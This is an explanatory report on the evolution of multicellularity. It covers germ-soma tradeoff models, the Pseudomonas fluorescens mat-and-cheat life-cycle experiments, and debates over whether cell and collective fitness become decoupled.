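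In the model, the positions of cells within a collective also make no difference. Position matters in the cyanobacterium *Anabaena*, which grows as a chain. Some of its cells become heterocysts, which capture nitrogen from the air and can never divide again. They supply nearby cells with nitrogen compounds and receive carbon compounds in return. Doulcier and colleagues report that 10 to 15 ordinary cells separate one heterocyst from the next. If all the heterocysts sat at one end, the average viability and fecundity in the model would be the same, but cells at the other end would be far from any source of nitrogen compounds.

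The fourth assumption, that every cell makes its best possible contribution, presupposes that natural selection has already optimized those contributions. It might not have, for several reasons. One developmental program controls all the cells, so a mutation that improves one type may harm another. Evolving a better arrangement may require passing through worse ones. The environment may also have changed recently, altering the tradeoff.

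In *Life history evolution and the origin of multicellularity*, Aleskerov and Tverskoy (2015) restate the original model's prediction that, under a convex tradeoff, half the cells should be germ and half soma, with one unspecialized cell if the total is odd. This is another problem for the model, because somatic cells in *V. carteri* outnumber germ cells by about 180 to one.

Cell size may explain much of this gap. Willensdorfer (2008), in *On the Evolution of Differentiated Multicellularity*, modelled organisms whose somatic cells can be smaller than their reproductive cells. Small somatic cells could greatly outnumber the reproductive cells, but in most cases they still had less total mass. *V. carteri* fits this pattern, because its dozen fully grown germ cells can take up more than five times as much space as all its somatic cells combined.

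In Willensdorfer's model, sterile cells are worth having only if each contributes more than twice as much to a shared task, such as swimming, as a reproductive cell does. This threshold assumes that all cells are the same size, that the organism's size is fixed, and that its fitness rises linearly with the cells' combined contribution to the task. The model includes only sterile and reproductive cells, so it does not consider the intermediate generalists that do as well as specialists in the linear version of Michod's model.

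Aleskerov and Tverskoy observe that the life-history model does not explain why cells live together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How multicellularity may have evolved without direct benefits* reports little evidence that the first groups of cells had a developed division of labour. It describes a model in which groups evolve without any direct advantage over single cells, because in a patchy environment they can escape competition or make better use of rich habitats. If so, specialization was a later improvement to groups that had formed for other reasons.

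### Specialization without a convex tradeoff

Convexity is only one way to make specialization advantageous. Cooper and colleagues identify two others: cells may differ from the start in what they do well, or helpers may direct their help to the cells that can make the best use of it. Their analysis agrees with a more general one that Rueffler and colleagues published in 2012.

The simpler case is when the cells differ. Suppose one cell can have a viability of up to 1 or a fecundity of up to 2, and another can have a viability of up to 2 or a fecundity of up to 1, with a straight tradeoff in each. If both split their effort equally, their total viability and total fecundity are each 1.5, and the product is 2.25. If each does only what it does best, the totals are each 2, and the product is 4. Aleskerov and Tverskoy proved more generally that if every cell has a different straight tradeoff,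 the best arrangement leaves at most one cell unspecialized. However, cells in a newly evolved multicellular organism are usually clones, so any differences would have to come from their surroundings.

The way cells are connected can favour specialization even when the cells are identical. In *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) modelled cells that share viability only with their immediate neighbours and cannot share fecundity. A rod-shaped cell, for example, must grow to about twice its length before it divides, and two cells cannot each grow halfway and combine their growth.

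Consider four cells in a ring. Each keeps a third of the viability it produces and gives a third to each of its two neighbours. The fitness of the group is the sum of every cell's fecundity multiplied by the viability it ends up with. With a straight tradeoff:

- Four generalists each have a fecundity of 1/2 and a viability of 1/2, so the group's fitness is 4 × 1/4 = 1.
- If helpers and reproductive cells alternate, each reproductive cell has a fecundity of 1 and receives 1/3 from each of two helpers, so the group's fitness is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

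Specialists win because most of the help goes to cells that reproduce. If all four cells shared equally with one another, helpers included, each reproductive cell would receive only 1/4 from each helper, and the group's fitness would be 1 again. Michod's model corresponds to this fully connected case.

In the ring, specialists can win even when returns diminish, meaning that doubling the effort put into a task less than doubles the result. Yanni and colleagues modelled this by raising each investment to the power 0.9. The generalists' fitness was then 1.15, while the specialists' was still 1.33. They also found similar results for many other sparse networks, including chains and branching trees. These shapes are common among simple multicellular organisms, and 1.2-billion-year-old fossils of red algae show chains of cells.

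Cooper and colleagues showed that specialization can be advantageous even in a fully connected group if helpers give away nearly all of what they produce. In a group of six cells with linear tradeoffs, each helper must give more than five-sixths of its output to the other cells. Some organisms meet this demanding condition. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, some cells form a stalk that helps the others disperse but does not benefit the stalk cells themselves.

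The more serious limitation they found is that the cells must coordinate. If each cell in the ring of four becomes a helper or a reproductive cell at random, some helpers will have only other helpers as neighbours, and some reproductive cells will receive no help. The group's average fitness then falls to 2/3, below the generalists' 1. Cooper and colleagues proved that without accelerating returns, random specialization never increases the fitness of a group of identical cells, whatever its structure. With accelerating returns it can, as in Michod's simulation, where groups of specialists formed at random still did more than twice as well as lone cells. A signalling system for assigning roles seems unlikely to evolve before there are roles to assign, so a convex tradeoff is the more plausible starting point. However, cells could also coordinate using an existing cue, such as the number of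 neighbours they have.

Similar obstacles may have faced the first social insects. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) lists a lack of coordination as one of the constraints on early bees and wasps that specialized as workers or egg-layers. Partners might also have been unequally productive, and an insect that gave up one job might have gained little in the other.

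When members are less closely related, conflict matters as well as efficiency. Cooper and West (2018), in *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, found that division of labour usually requires a large gain in efficiency and little conflict within the group. However, it can evolve despite considerable conflict if members cannot survive or reproduce without cooperation (University of Oxford, *The evolution of division of labour*). Cooper and West also found that once labour is divided, selection tends to favour extreme specialization, in which some members depend completely on the help of others.

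Coordination may be easier to achieve than these models suggest. In *Division of labour and the evolution of multicellularity*, Ispolatov, Ackermann and Doebeli (2011) considered pairs of identical cells that need two products but make them inefficiently if they make both at once. Many single-celled organisms handle such conflicts by alternating between tasks, switching when one product runs low. If a neighbour keeps supplying that product, nothing triggers the switch. Two cells can then settle into different roles using a mechanism each already had.

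In one version of this model, a cell living alone reproduces at a rate of at most 0.866, while each cell in a specialized pair reproduces at a rate of 1.45. The members gain from specializing because both continue to reproduce. Division of labour therefore does not always lower members' fitness. It does in Michod's model because reproduction is one of the jobs the cells divide.

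## The Pseudomonas experiment in which line fitness rose and cell fitness fell

In Michod's model, specialization raises the fitness of a collective while the average fitness of its cells falls. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) reported a similar pattern in living bacteria. The experiment began with cells that cooperate to build a floating mat and free-riders that destroy it, rather than with two kinds of specialist.

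### The mat and its cheats

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* needs oxygen, but in an unshaken vial of broth its swimming cells soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Some mutants make too much cellulose, which glues daughter cells together after division. Their descendants spread across the surface in a layer one cell thick, attach to the glass, and build a thick mat, where they have plenty of oxygen. Biologists call these mutants "wrinkly spreaders" and the original cells "smooth", after the look of their colonies on agar plates. This report uses the plainer names "sticky" and "smooth".

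Making glue slows a cell's growth, but it gives the whole mat access to oxygen. Further mutations then produce smooth cells inside the mat. These cells grow faster than their sticky neighbours and get the same oxygen, but they add nothing to the mat's strength, so biologists call them cheats. The mat is not buoyant, so it breaks up and sinks as it gets heavier and the cheats multiply.

Rainey and Rainey presented this system in 2003 as an evolutionary transition from single cells to cooperating groups. But a mat that sinks leaves no offspring mats. Selection can favour mats that last longer, yet whatever prolonged their survival disappears with them. Explaining the reproduction of collectives by selection among collectives is circular, because such selection works well only if collectives already reproduce.

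In *Cheats as first propagules*, Rainey and Kerr (2010) proposed that cheats could help mats reproduce. (A propagule is a cell or group of cells that starts a new organism.) When a mat collapses, its smooth cells, the cheats, can swim away. If a mutation makes one of their descendants sticky again, that cell can found a mat somewhere else. The mat then acts as a primitive soma and the cheats as a primitive germ line. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*, Rainey's research group concedes that this is "a clumsy life cycle", because every switch between sticky and smooth cells relies on a mutation. The group imagines the cycle taking place in a pond full of reeds, each of which can support one mat.

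Cheats shorten a mat's life, but they are its only way to reproduce. Rainey and Kerr modelled this conflict on a computer, with a cheat leaving six daughter cells on average and a sticky cell four, while each cheat added ten times as much to the risk of collapse. A high mutation rate worked best when there were always free sites for new mats, because it produced cheats early. When free sites were rare, a lower rate did better, because mats lived longer and released more cheats in the end. The rate at which a mat produces cheats can therefore evolve like any other inherited trait.

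### Ten generations of mats

Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the proposal by forcing mats to reproduce through smooth cells. Each generation had two phases:

1. A colony of sticky cells goes into a fresh vial and grows for six days. If there is no intact mat at the end, the line dies.
2. The researchers break up the mat and spread a tiny sample on agar. If no smooth colonies appear, the line dies. Otherwise they pool all the smooth colonies and use them to start a second vial.
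3. After three days they spread another sample. If no sticky colonies appear, the line dies. Otherwise they pick one colony of the commonest sticky type, which founds the next mat.

A "line" is the resulting succession of mats. Since a colony on agar normally grows from one cell, every new mat passes through a single-cell bottleneck and starts without cheats. The sample in the second step was about one part in 240 million of the vial's contents, so a mat needed hundreds of millions of smooth cells to be reasonably sure of continuing its line.

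In a first trial, the researchers started 120 lines and let each survive or die on its own. All had died by the sixth generation, mostly because their mats had not produced enough smooth cells by day six. Each generation needed one mutation to lose the glue and another to regain it, and these did not always occur in time.

For the main run, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line died, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. Each population needed about five replacements per generation, but after ten generations all 15 still contained living lines.

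Replacement was decisive because it allowed a successful line to leave more than one descendant. The researchers did much of this reproduction themselves, by picking the colonies and filling the empty vials. The bacteria could evolve to get better at completing the life cycle that the researchers had imposed.

### What the two scores count

To measure the effect of evolution, the researchers took one sticky type from each population at the end of the run. They had 14 because they could not revive one from the freezer. For comparison, they isolated 15 ancestral sticky types, each a single mutation away from the original smooth strain. They tested every type against the same reference strain, which carried a gene that turns its colonies blue.

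Line fitness is based on the number of offspring mats produced over one full life cycle of nine days. The researchers started eight vials with the type being tested. After six days they pooled the surviving mats, mixed smooth cells from them with cells of the reference strain, and started eight new vials with the mixture. Three days later they checked which competitor had produced the most common sticky colony in each vial. A type that won in six of the eight vials would score 0.75. They repeated the test three times for each type.

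Cell fitness is the total number of sticky and smooth cells in a mat at the end of the six-day phase. It doesn't measure what happens in the three days that follow, or whether any of the cells have descendants in the next mat.

Line fitness rose (P = 0.039) and cell fitness fell (P = 0.0027). If evolution had made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time for lines and 0.3% of the time for cells. The evidence that cell fitness fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that line fitness rose.

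Mats from evolved lines had fewer cells but were better at leaving offspring because they failed less often to produce the next type of cell. The researchers sampled vials every day, for twice the usual length of each phase, and found that evolved lines produced the next type earlier and in more of the vials (P = 0.0197). During the mat phase, this ability peaked on day six, when the experiment had required it. In the vials that did make the switch, evolved lines had no more cells of the new type than the ancestors did, and often fewer.

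The maximum growth rate of smooth cells did not differ significantly between the evolved lines and their ancestors (P = 0.13), so the claim that cell fitness fell is based on the number of cells per mat.

### A switch made from a copying error

Line 17, the fittest, had evolved to switch unusually fast between sticky and smooth. If each switch had taken one mutation, its genome in the eleventh generation would have differed from the original strain's by about 21 mutations, but the researchers found 53. A change to a single DNA letter in *mutS*, a gene that helps repair copying errors, caused the extra mutations.

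The most important error was a change in the length of a run of seven Gs (G is one of the four DNA letters) in *wspR*, a gene that can turn on cellulose production. Runs like this are easy to miscopy, and without a working *mutS* the cell often fails to correct the mistake. A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, so an eighth G garbles everything after it and disables the protein, which turns a sticky cell smooth. Another copying error can remove the extra G and make the cell sticky again.

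To check that *mutS* was responsible, the researchers restored the normal version of the gene in line 17. Lines that kept the faulty version could complete an accelerated life cycle on a 24-hour schedule, but the restored lines died out before finishing one generation. The restored lines could complete the cycle when given 48 hours, though less reliably, and with one exception their changes no longer involved the run of Gs.

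The switch depended on earlier mutations that had closed off other genetic routes to stickiness. It arose in one line and spread through all eight lines of its population, so it cannot alone explain the average improvement across 14 populations. It is also a crude substitute for development. In *Volvox carteri*, germ and somatic cells carry the same genes but use different ones. In line 17, a cell changes its role by changing its DNA, and the faulty repair gene that makes this possible also raises the mutation rate elsewhere in the genome.

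### Removing the cheats

The main experiment combined single-cell bottlenecks, selection among lines, and a life cycle that alternated between two types of cell. To isolate the effect of the life cycle, the researchers ran a second experiment of the same size in parallel. In this one, they kept sticky colonies and discarded smooth ones at the end of the six-day phase, so mats reproduced from pieces of themselves.

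| | Cheats kept | Cheats purged |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that start the three-day phase | Smooth | Sticky |
| Line fitness after ten generations | Rose (P = 0.039) | Rose (P < 0.0001) |
| Cells per mat | Fell (P = 0.0027) | Rose (P = 0.036) |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and less reliable |

Line fitness rose in both regimes. In the regime that purged cheats, however, the number of cells per mat also rose, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues could explain the success of the lines entirely by the success of their cells. The two gains in line fitness can't be compared in size, because the researchers scored each regime against a different reference strain.

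The philosopher Walter Veit draws on this contrast in *Evolution of multicellularity* (2019) to argue that biologists should stop treating cheats as an obstacle to multicellular life and see them as the key to it. The experiment supports only part of that claim. Purged lines also improved, so lines do not need cheats to adapt. In the other regime, the researchers made smooth cells essential by ending every line that lacked them. The comparison does show that the alternating life cycle, rather than the bottleneck or the selection among lines, made the two scores move in opposite directions.

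Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of individual cells could no longer explain the fitness of the evolved lines, so the two had become decoupled. They took this as a sign that selection had begun to shift from cells to collectives. Cells in the experiment divide about once an hour, while lines reproduce every nine days, and they argued that selection over the longer period had overcome short-term benefits to cells. Bourrat and colleagues, who include Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey, later objected that the two fitness scores cover different timescales, and pointed to two evolved lines that had improved on both.

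### What happened to the lines afterwards

If selection among lines produced the result, weakening that selection should favour cell fitness again. *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of the life cycle, one in which lines never mixed and one in which cells from different lines competed during the dispersal phase, when the population consists of smooth cells. Mixing favoured traits that help cells grow at the expense of traits that help the group, and a mathematical model gave the same result. A fast-growing smooth cell can take over a shared vial even if its descendants would make poor mats. The paper concluded that the germ-like phase has to stay separate from other lines, just as the mat does.

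Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took line 17 through ten more generations, with and without its switch, in standard vials and in vials twice as wide. Each of the four treatments had 48 lines. The wide vials were a harder test, since 40 of 96 mats collapsed there in the first generation, compared with 3 of 96 in the standard ones.

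In standard vials, lines with the switch rarely died, while lines without it died often. In wide vials, all the lines without the switch would have been extinct by the third generation if a mutation in *mutL*, another repair gene, had not appeared in one vial in the second. The mutation made smooth cells much better at producing sticky ones, and by the tenth generation every surviving line descended from that vial. When the researchers reversed the mutation, most of the benefit disappeared, so selection for reliable switching had produced a second solution of the same general kind.

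Lines with the switch in standard vials became somewhat worse at surviving as the experiment went on. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that this probably happened because so few lines died and had to be replaced that selection inside the vials gradually eroded the traits that had made the lines successful. This explanation fits the result of the mixing experiment.

They also doubt that this protocol could produce true developmental control, in which cells change roles without mutating. The researchers recognize germ and soma by the shape of colonies on agar, and a cell that could switch freely between the two would not form colonies of a fixed shape. They say that such control has appeared in lines from a revised version of the experiment, but those results were still unpublished in 2025.

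Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, followed the evolution of switching for much longer. They started four populations of eight lines each with bacteria from the 2014 experiment and ran them for up to three years. This time a single colony passed through the bottleneck at both stages. One population died out. In two others, faulty repair genes raised the genome-wide mutation rate at least 300-fold.

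The fourth population evolved a more precise way to switch between smooth and sticky cells. Its lines came to rely on mutations in one gene, whose protein normally keeps cells smooth. A seven-letter stretch near the start of this gene, GGTGCCC, began to duplicate. One extra copy adds seven letters, which is not a multiple of three, so the gene stops working and the cell becomes sticky. Losing that copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Each added copy makes another gain or loss more likely. With five extra copies, mutations of this kind were about 10,000 times as frequent in this gene as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome stayed the same. The share of lines that died at each change of type fell from 26% to 10%.

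When the researchers then used much smaller populations and allowed only 24 hours for each change, some lines accumulated up to 16 extra copies. Disease-causing bacteria carry similar repeats, which help them change their surface and escape the immune system.

Barnett and colleagues write that selection on lines "served to align cell and lineage fitness", and do not describe this outcome as decoupling. Their reason is that every mutation leading to the repeats immediately benefited the cell that carried it, by making it sticky or smooth, whichever was better at the time. Cells that switched early also had more time to pick up other useful mutations. In one line, two such mutations together raised the competitive fitness of sticky cells by about 40%.

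## How the choice of timescale produces the appearance of decoupling

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, the score for lines covered nine days, but the score for cells covered only the first six. A made-up example shows how such a mismatch can make the fitness of collectives appear decoupled from that of their members.

Suppose every collective starts from a single cell. At the end of a cycle, each surviving collective founds one new collective for every ten cells it contains, and the rest of its cells die. Type A collectives grow to 100 cells but have a 10% chance of surviving. Type B collectives grow to 40 cells and have a 50% chance. The table shows one cycle for 100 collectives of each type.

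| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Founding cells | 100 | 100 |
| Cells after growth | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Collectives that survive | 10 | 50 |
| Cells in surviving collectives | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| New collectives, each with one founding cell | 100 | 200 |

Suppose that B evolved from A. A researcher who counted the cells in full-grown collectives would see the number fall from 100 to 40. Counting the collectives from one cycle to the next would show that A's stay constant in number while B's double. Together, these results are a decoupling observation.

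The conflict disappears if the researcher counts cells over the full cycle, as with collectives. A's 100 founding cells give rise to 100 founding cells in the next cycle and B's to 200, so the cells multiply by 1 and by 2, just as the collectives do. By the end of the third growth phase, B even has more cells in total, 16,000 to A's 10,000. A's cells do better only until the growth phase ends, when nine in ten of them die with their collectives.

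### Rules for comparing fitness

Bourrat and colleagues (2022) set out when a comparison between two fitnesses is valid. Both measurements must cover the same events, which has three consequences:

- **Same length of time.** Counts per generation mislead when generations differ in length.
- **Same environment.** If one of two identical plants gets more nutrients, it will produce more seeds. The plants still have the same fitness, because they do not differ in any way that natural selection could favour.
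- **Same sequence of environments.** If one organism lives in a first environment, and another lives in the first and then in a second, their results do not predict which would win in either environment or in the sequence.

When environments change at random, both organisms need only face the same mix of environments and the same chances of moving between them. The rules also assume that an organism's type does not affect which environment it ends up in. If one plant gets more nutrients because it grows deeper roots, the extra seeds count towards its fitness.

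The cell count in the two-type example breaks the last rule in the list. It covers only the growth phase, while the count of collectives also covers the round of death and reproduction that follows.

Bourrat (2015) had already made this objection to the accounts of Michod and Okasha in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, arguing that measuring the two levels over different periods amounts to measuring them in different environments. The same reasoning applies to species. *Pierrick Bourrat on levels, time, and fitness, part 2*, a commentary on his argument, explains that biologists usually measure an organism's fitness over one generation, but a species' fitness by how often it dies out or splits, sometimes over millions of years. If a trait scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, two selection processes may be opposing each other, or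 a single process could be favouring the trait in the short term and working against it in the long term.

### Three ways to measure a member's fitness

Bourrat and colleagues proved that the agreement in the two-type example was not a coincidence. Their model sorts collectives into classes by size. In each time step, a collective in class i has a probability γᵢ of growing into the next class, μᵢ of shrinking into the class below, and δᵢ of dying. Otherwise it stays the same size. It also produces an average of βᵢ new collectives of the smallest size.

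These rates form a grid of numbers called a projection matrix. Multiplying the number of collectives in each class by this matrix gives the numbers one step later. In most populations of this kind, the mix of sizes eventually settles. From then on, every class multiplies by the same factor in each step. This factor, λ, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and its natural logarithm is the long-run growth rate of the collectives, which is their whole-life-cycle fitness:

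F = ln λ

A population with only two sizes is enough to show how this works. In each step, 50% of one-celled collectives become two-celled, 30% die and 20% stay as they are. They also produce an average of 0.2 new one-celled collectives each. Of the two-celled collectives, 20% die and 80% stay as they are, and they produce an average of 1.2 new one-celled collectives each. The numbers in the next step are therefore:

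- One-celled: 0.4 × (one-celled now) + 1.2 × (two-celled now)
- Two-celled: 0.5 × (one-celled now) + 0.8 × (two-celled now)

If there are 600 one-celled and 500 two-celled collectives, there will be 840 and 700 in the next step. Both numbers grow by a factor of 1.4, so λ = 1.4 and F = 0.34.

There are at least three ways to measure the fitness of the cells in this population, and each counts different events.

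**Within-collective fitness (f1)** counts the cells that appear and disappear inside a collective and ignores the birth and death of collectives. It is f1 = ln(1 − μ₁ + (k₂ − 1)γ₁), where k₂ is the number of cells in a collective of the second size. Here, half of all single cells become two in each step, so f1 = ln 1.5 = 0.41.

**Counterfactual fitness (f2)** is the growth rate the cells would have if they could never form larger collectives. Its formula is f2 = ln(1 − δ₁ + β₁). In the example, f2 = ln 0.9 = −0.11, so a population of cells living alone would shrink by 10% per step.

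The third measure, **f3**, counts every cell through every event, inside collectives and between them. The 600 one-celled and 500 two-celled collectives contain 1,600 cells, and one step later there are 2,240. The number of cells has grown by a factor of 1.4, so f3 = 0.34, the same as F.

f1 and f2 need not change in the same direction as F, or as each other. For example, if single cells became more likely to grow into pairs, f1 would rise but f2 would stay the same, because the formula for f2 does not include γ.

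### Why f3 must equal F

The number of cells in a population equals the number of collectives multiplied by their average size. The growth rate of the cells is therefore the growth rate of the collectives plus the growth rate of the average size. Once the mix of sizes has settled, the average size stops changing, so cells and collectives grow at the same rate.

In the model, the number of cells is n = k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + …, where cⱼ is the number of collectives in class j and kⱼ is the number of cells in each. If every cⱼ is multiplied by λ, n is too, and therefore f3 = ln λ = F.

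The most important condition is a stable mix of sizes. Suppose the population above starts with 1,000 one-celled collectives instead. After one step there are 400 one-celled and 500 two-celled collectives, so the number of collectives has fallen by 10% and the number of cells has risen by 40%. The rates differ because the average size rose from 1 cell to about 1.6, and this rise cannot continue. By the fourth step, cells and collectives are both growing by about 40% per step.

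For the same reason, the counts of cells and collectives agree only if both run from one point in the life cycle to the same point in a later cycle, when the collectives are back to the same size. Measuring both over the same stretch of time is not enough. During the growth phase of the two-type example, A's cells multiply by 100 while the number of A collectives stays the same.

To guarantee a stable mix, the model limits the size of collectives, keeps the rates constant at every population size, and allows collectives to move between all the size classes. Real populations may not meet these conditions exactly, but a limit on size is enough to keep the two growth rates close over long periods. Volvocine algae have between one and about 50,000 cells, so over any period, the growth in the number of cells and the growth in the number of colonies can differ by a factor of at most 50,000. This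 is a large difference over one generation, but over 1,000 generations it comes to only about 1% per generation.

The equality fails if collectives can grow without limit. In the earlier example, a type doubles its collectives and triples its members every generation, so f3 stays above F forever. Bourrat and colleagues accept that this would be genuine decoupling but do not consider it realistic for an evolutionary transition.

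The proof does not need Michod's assumption that the viability of a collective is the sum or average of its cells' contributions, but it does assume that all members are genetically identical. It also leaves out free-riders and competition between collectives and cells living alone. The equality concerns only the total number of cells, so a mutant can still spread inside a collective at the expense of its neighbours.

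An f3 equal to F is also compatible with sterile somatic cells. A *Volvox carteri* colony with 12 germ cells and 2,190 somatic cells can produce 12 daughter colonies. If they all survive and grow to the size of the parent colony, the numbers of colonies and somatic cells both multiply by 12, although none of the original somatic cells has left a descendant. The equality therefore does not mean that a somatic cell reproduces as well as its colony does.

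Michod's fitness of zero is the fitness a specialized cell would have without its neighbours. Bourrat objects to treating this as the cell's actual fitness. Cells survive and divide while a colony develops, and a germ cell with no viability would die before it could reproduce.

### What the Pseudomonas scores measured

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, line fitness was the closest score to F, because it covered a full life cycle, although only one. The number of cells per mat corresponds to f1, because it reflects growth inside a mat but not whether the mat leaves offspring. Growth in shaken broth, where mats cannot form, is close to f2, and the researchers did not measure f3.

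Bourrat and colleagues say that a full-cycle cell count would have been the ideal comparison but was practically impossible. It would have meant counting cells and mats at the same time over several cycles. One likely difficulty is that the experimenters transferred only a tiny sample of cells each time, so the number entering the next phase depended on the procedure as well as on the bacteria.

We can use the proof to estimate what such a count would have shown if the lines had been free to multiply. Suppose that evolved mats have 20% fewer cells than ancestral ones but leave two offspring mats per cycle instead of one. Because the number of evolved mats doubles every cycle, the one-time loss of cells per mat is soon outweighed. After five cycles, one evolved mat has become 32, which together hold about 26 times as many cells as the single mat descended from an ancestral one. The evolved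 cells would have been fitter than their ancestors over the full cycle, despite their lower score after six days.

### How patches make slow growth pay

The two-type example assumed that the collectives with fewer cells survived better. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, showed how an environment could favour slower growth without this assumption, and without cells that stick together or cooperate. They call this ecological scaffolding, because the environment provides a structure that makes groups of cells reproduce.

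In their model, food comes in separate patches, and a single cell colonizes each one. Its descendants multiply, use up the food and start to die. After a fixed time T, something like wind or a splash of water carries some cells to new patches, and the rest are lost. Every living cell is equally likely to found a new patch, so a patch with twice as many living cells founds twice as many new patches on average.

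Two equations describe what happens inside a patch:

- Food: dy/dt = −βxy
- Cells: dx/dt = (βy − 1)x

Here y is the fraction of the food that remains, x is the number of cells relative to the initial amount of food, and β is the cells' growth rate. The unit of time is the average lifetime of a cell. The population grows while βy is greater than 1 and shrinks once there is so little food left that βy falls below 1.

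The table gives approximate solutions for two growth rates, in a patch that starts with one cell and enough food to produce a million more.

| | Fast cells (β = 1.8) | Slow cells (β = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak | 16.5 | 31 |
| Cells at peak | 118,000 | 45,000 |
| Cells at T = 10 | 3,000 | 55 |
| Cells at T = 30 | 350 | 45,000 |

If dispersal comes early, the fast cells colonize over 50 times as many new patches as the slow ones. If it comes late, the fast cells' population has already collapsed, and the slow cells colonize over 100 times as many patches as the fast ones. Black and colleagues compare this to disease, where a germ that multiplies so fast that it kills its host before it can infect anyone else will die out.

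They then let the growth rate evolve through mutation, starting at 1.8 with an upper limit of 2. In 50 simulations with late dispersal (T = 30), the average growth rate fell over 200 generations while the number of cells per patch at dispersal rose. By the usual scores, cell fitness had fallen and patch fitness had risen. Changing only the time of dispersal, to an earlier one (T = 10), made growth rate and patch size both rise, so both scores rose.

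Late dispersal alone would not let slow cells win, because fast cells still outgrow them whenever they share a patch. In the two-type example, if A and B cells live in the same collective, they survive or die together. If A's cells still multiply to 100 while B's multiply to 40, A supplies 71% of the founders, whatever the chance of survival. B can win only if its cells live apart from A's. In the model of Black and colleagues, founding each patch with one cell keeps the types apart, since a new mutant has too little time to become common before the next dispersal.

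### Sterile cells in a patch

Black and colleagues also tested whether patches could favour cells that never reproduce. They added a second type, S, which eats food but can neither divide nor disperse. The ordinary cells, G, produce an S cell with probability q each time they reproduce, and q can evolve. When S cells did nothing useful, q fell to zero under both early and late dispersal.

In another version, S cells helped G cells disperse, for example by attracting an animal that carried them. The chance that a patch supplied a founder was proportional to (1 + 200s)g, where s and g are the numbers of S and G cells relative to the initial amount of food. With late dispersal, q rose to about 0.08, so roughly one reproduction in 12 produced a sterile cell. With early dispersal, S cells did not evolve unless the researchers allowed growth rates above 2, because a patch's success depended on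 how fast its G cells grew, and making S cells slowed that growth.

This result shows that sterile cells can evolve in such an environment, but not that they are likely to. The researchers chose the value of 200, which is large enough that 5,000 S cells double the chances of a patch with a million units of food. Black and colleagues suggest that a similar division exists in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Some of its cells trigger inflammation in the gut and die from the host's immune response, while other, faster-growing cells benefit from the inflammation.

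The model also requires every patch to disperse at the same moment. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* presents a later model in which generations of collectives overlap and the patches form a network. Even so, Black and colleagues think suitable conditions are probably rare in nature, which could help explain why transitions to multicellular life are also rare.

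### No transfer, but a real observation

f3 and F are equal and rise and fall together, because they are the same growth rate in different units. Members therefore cannot literally transfer fitness to the collective over the full life cycle, since that would require f3 to fall as F rose.

In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat draws the broader conclusion that selection on collectives is a by-product of selection on individuals. This fits his view that MLS1 and MLS2 are perspectives on a single process. His later paper *Transitions in evolution* notes that Damuth and Heisler also considered both "aspects of any multilevel selection situation".

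Equal growth rates do not establish this broader claim, because they do not show what caused the growth. In the scaffolding model, the same fast cells win or lose depending on when dispersal happens and whether they share a patch with slow cells, so division rate alone cannot explain the outcome. The structure of the population affects which cells win, whether biologists call this selection between patches or, as Black and colleagues prefer, selection over a longer timescale.

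The argument also does not invalidate observations of decoupling. Within-collective fitness is the right measure for some questions, such as which mutant cells will take over a body and cause cancer. Free-riders are a threat when growth inside the collective (f1) falls while success over the full cycle (F) rises.

The scaffolding model also illustrates why apparent decoupling is weak evidence of a new individual. Its patches show apparent decoupling even though they are not organisms. Their cells need not stick together, and changes in the cells' growth rate fully explain the patches' success. If food were spread evenly, the collectives would cease to exist.

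## Counterfactual fitness and the rival marker of tradeoff breaking

Over a full life cycle, cells and the collectives they form multiply at the same rate, so one level cannot lose fitness while the other gains it. This result does not affect the version of fitness decoupling that Michod now defends. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, agree that cells and groups have equal fitness in their models of early colonial algae. They argue instead that a transition lowers counterfactual fitness (f2), the fitness a cell with the same traits would have if it lived alone. A *Volvox* somatic cell, for example, belongs to a colony that reproduces well but would leave no descendants by itself.

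### Groups that make no difference

Shelton and Michod introduced counterfactual fitness in *Group Selection and Group Adaptation During a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2014) to address a puzzle about selection on groups. Suppose fast deer are better at escaping predators, and a biologist divides a population into herds at random. Some herds will happen to contain more fast deer, so more of their members will survive. This looks like selection among herds, but each deer's survival depends only on its own speed. Shelton and Michod call such a herd a pseudo-group because its members would do just as well outside it.

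A standard formula, the Price equation, does not separate pseudo-groups from real ones. It attributes change to selection among groups whenever groups with more of a trait are fitter on average. The cells of a small volvocine colony are clones, so all the variation lies between colonies. The equation would therefore attribute everything to selection among colonies, even if living together had no effect on the cells. Shelton and Michod divide the change differently:

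Δz̄ = Cov(Δw, z)/w̄ + Cov(Ω, z)/w̄

- z is the value of a trait in a colony's cells, and Δz̄ is the change in its average over one generation.
- w is the cells' actual fitness, and w̄ is its average across the population.
- Ω is their counterfactual fitness.
- Δw is w − Ω, the difference that living in the colony makes.

The term with Ω is the change that would happen if colonies had no effect. The term with Δw is the additional change due to life in a colony. It is zero in a pseudo-group because w and Ω are equal there.

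For example, suppose half the colonies in a population have cells that lose their flagella early (z = 0), and the other half have cells that keep them longer (z = 1). In colonies, each z = 0 cell leaves two offspring and each z = 1 cell leaves three. Alone, a z = 0 cell would leave three and a z = 1 cell would leave two.

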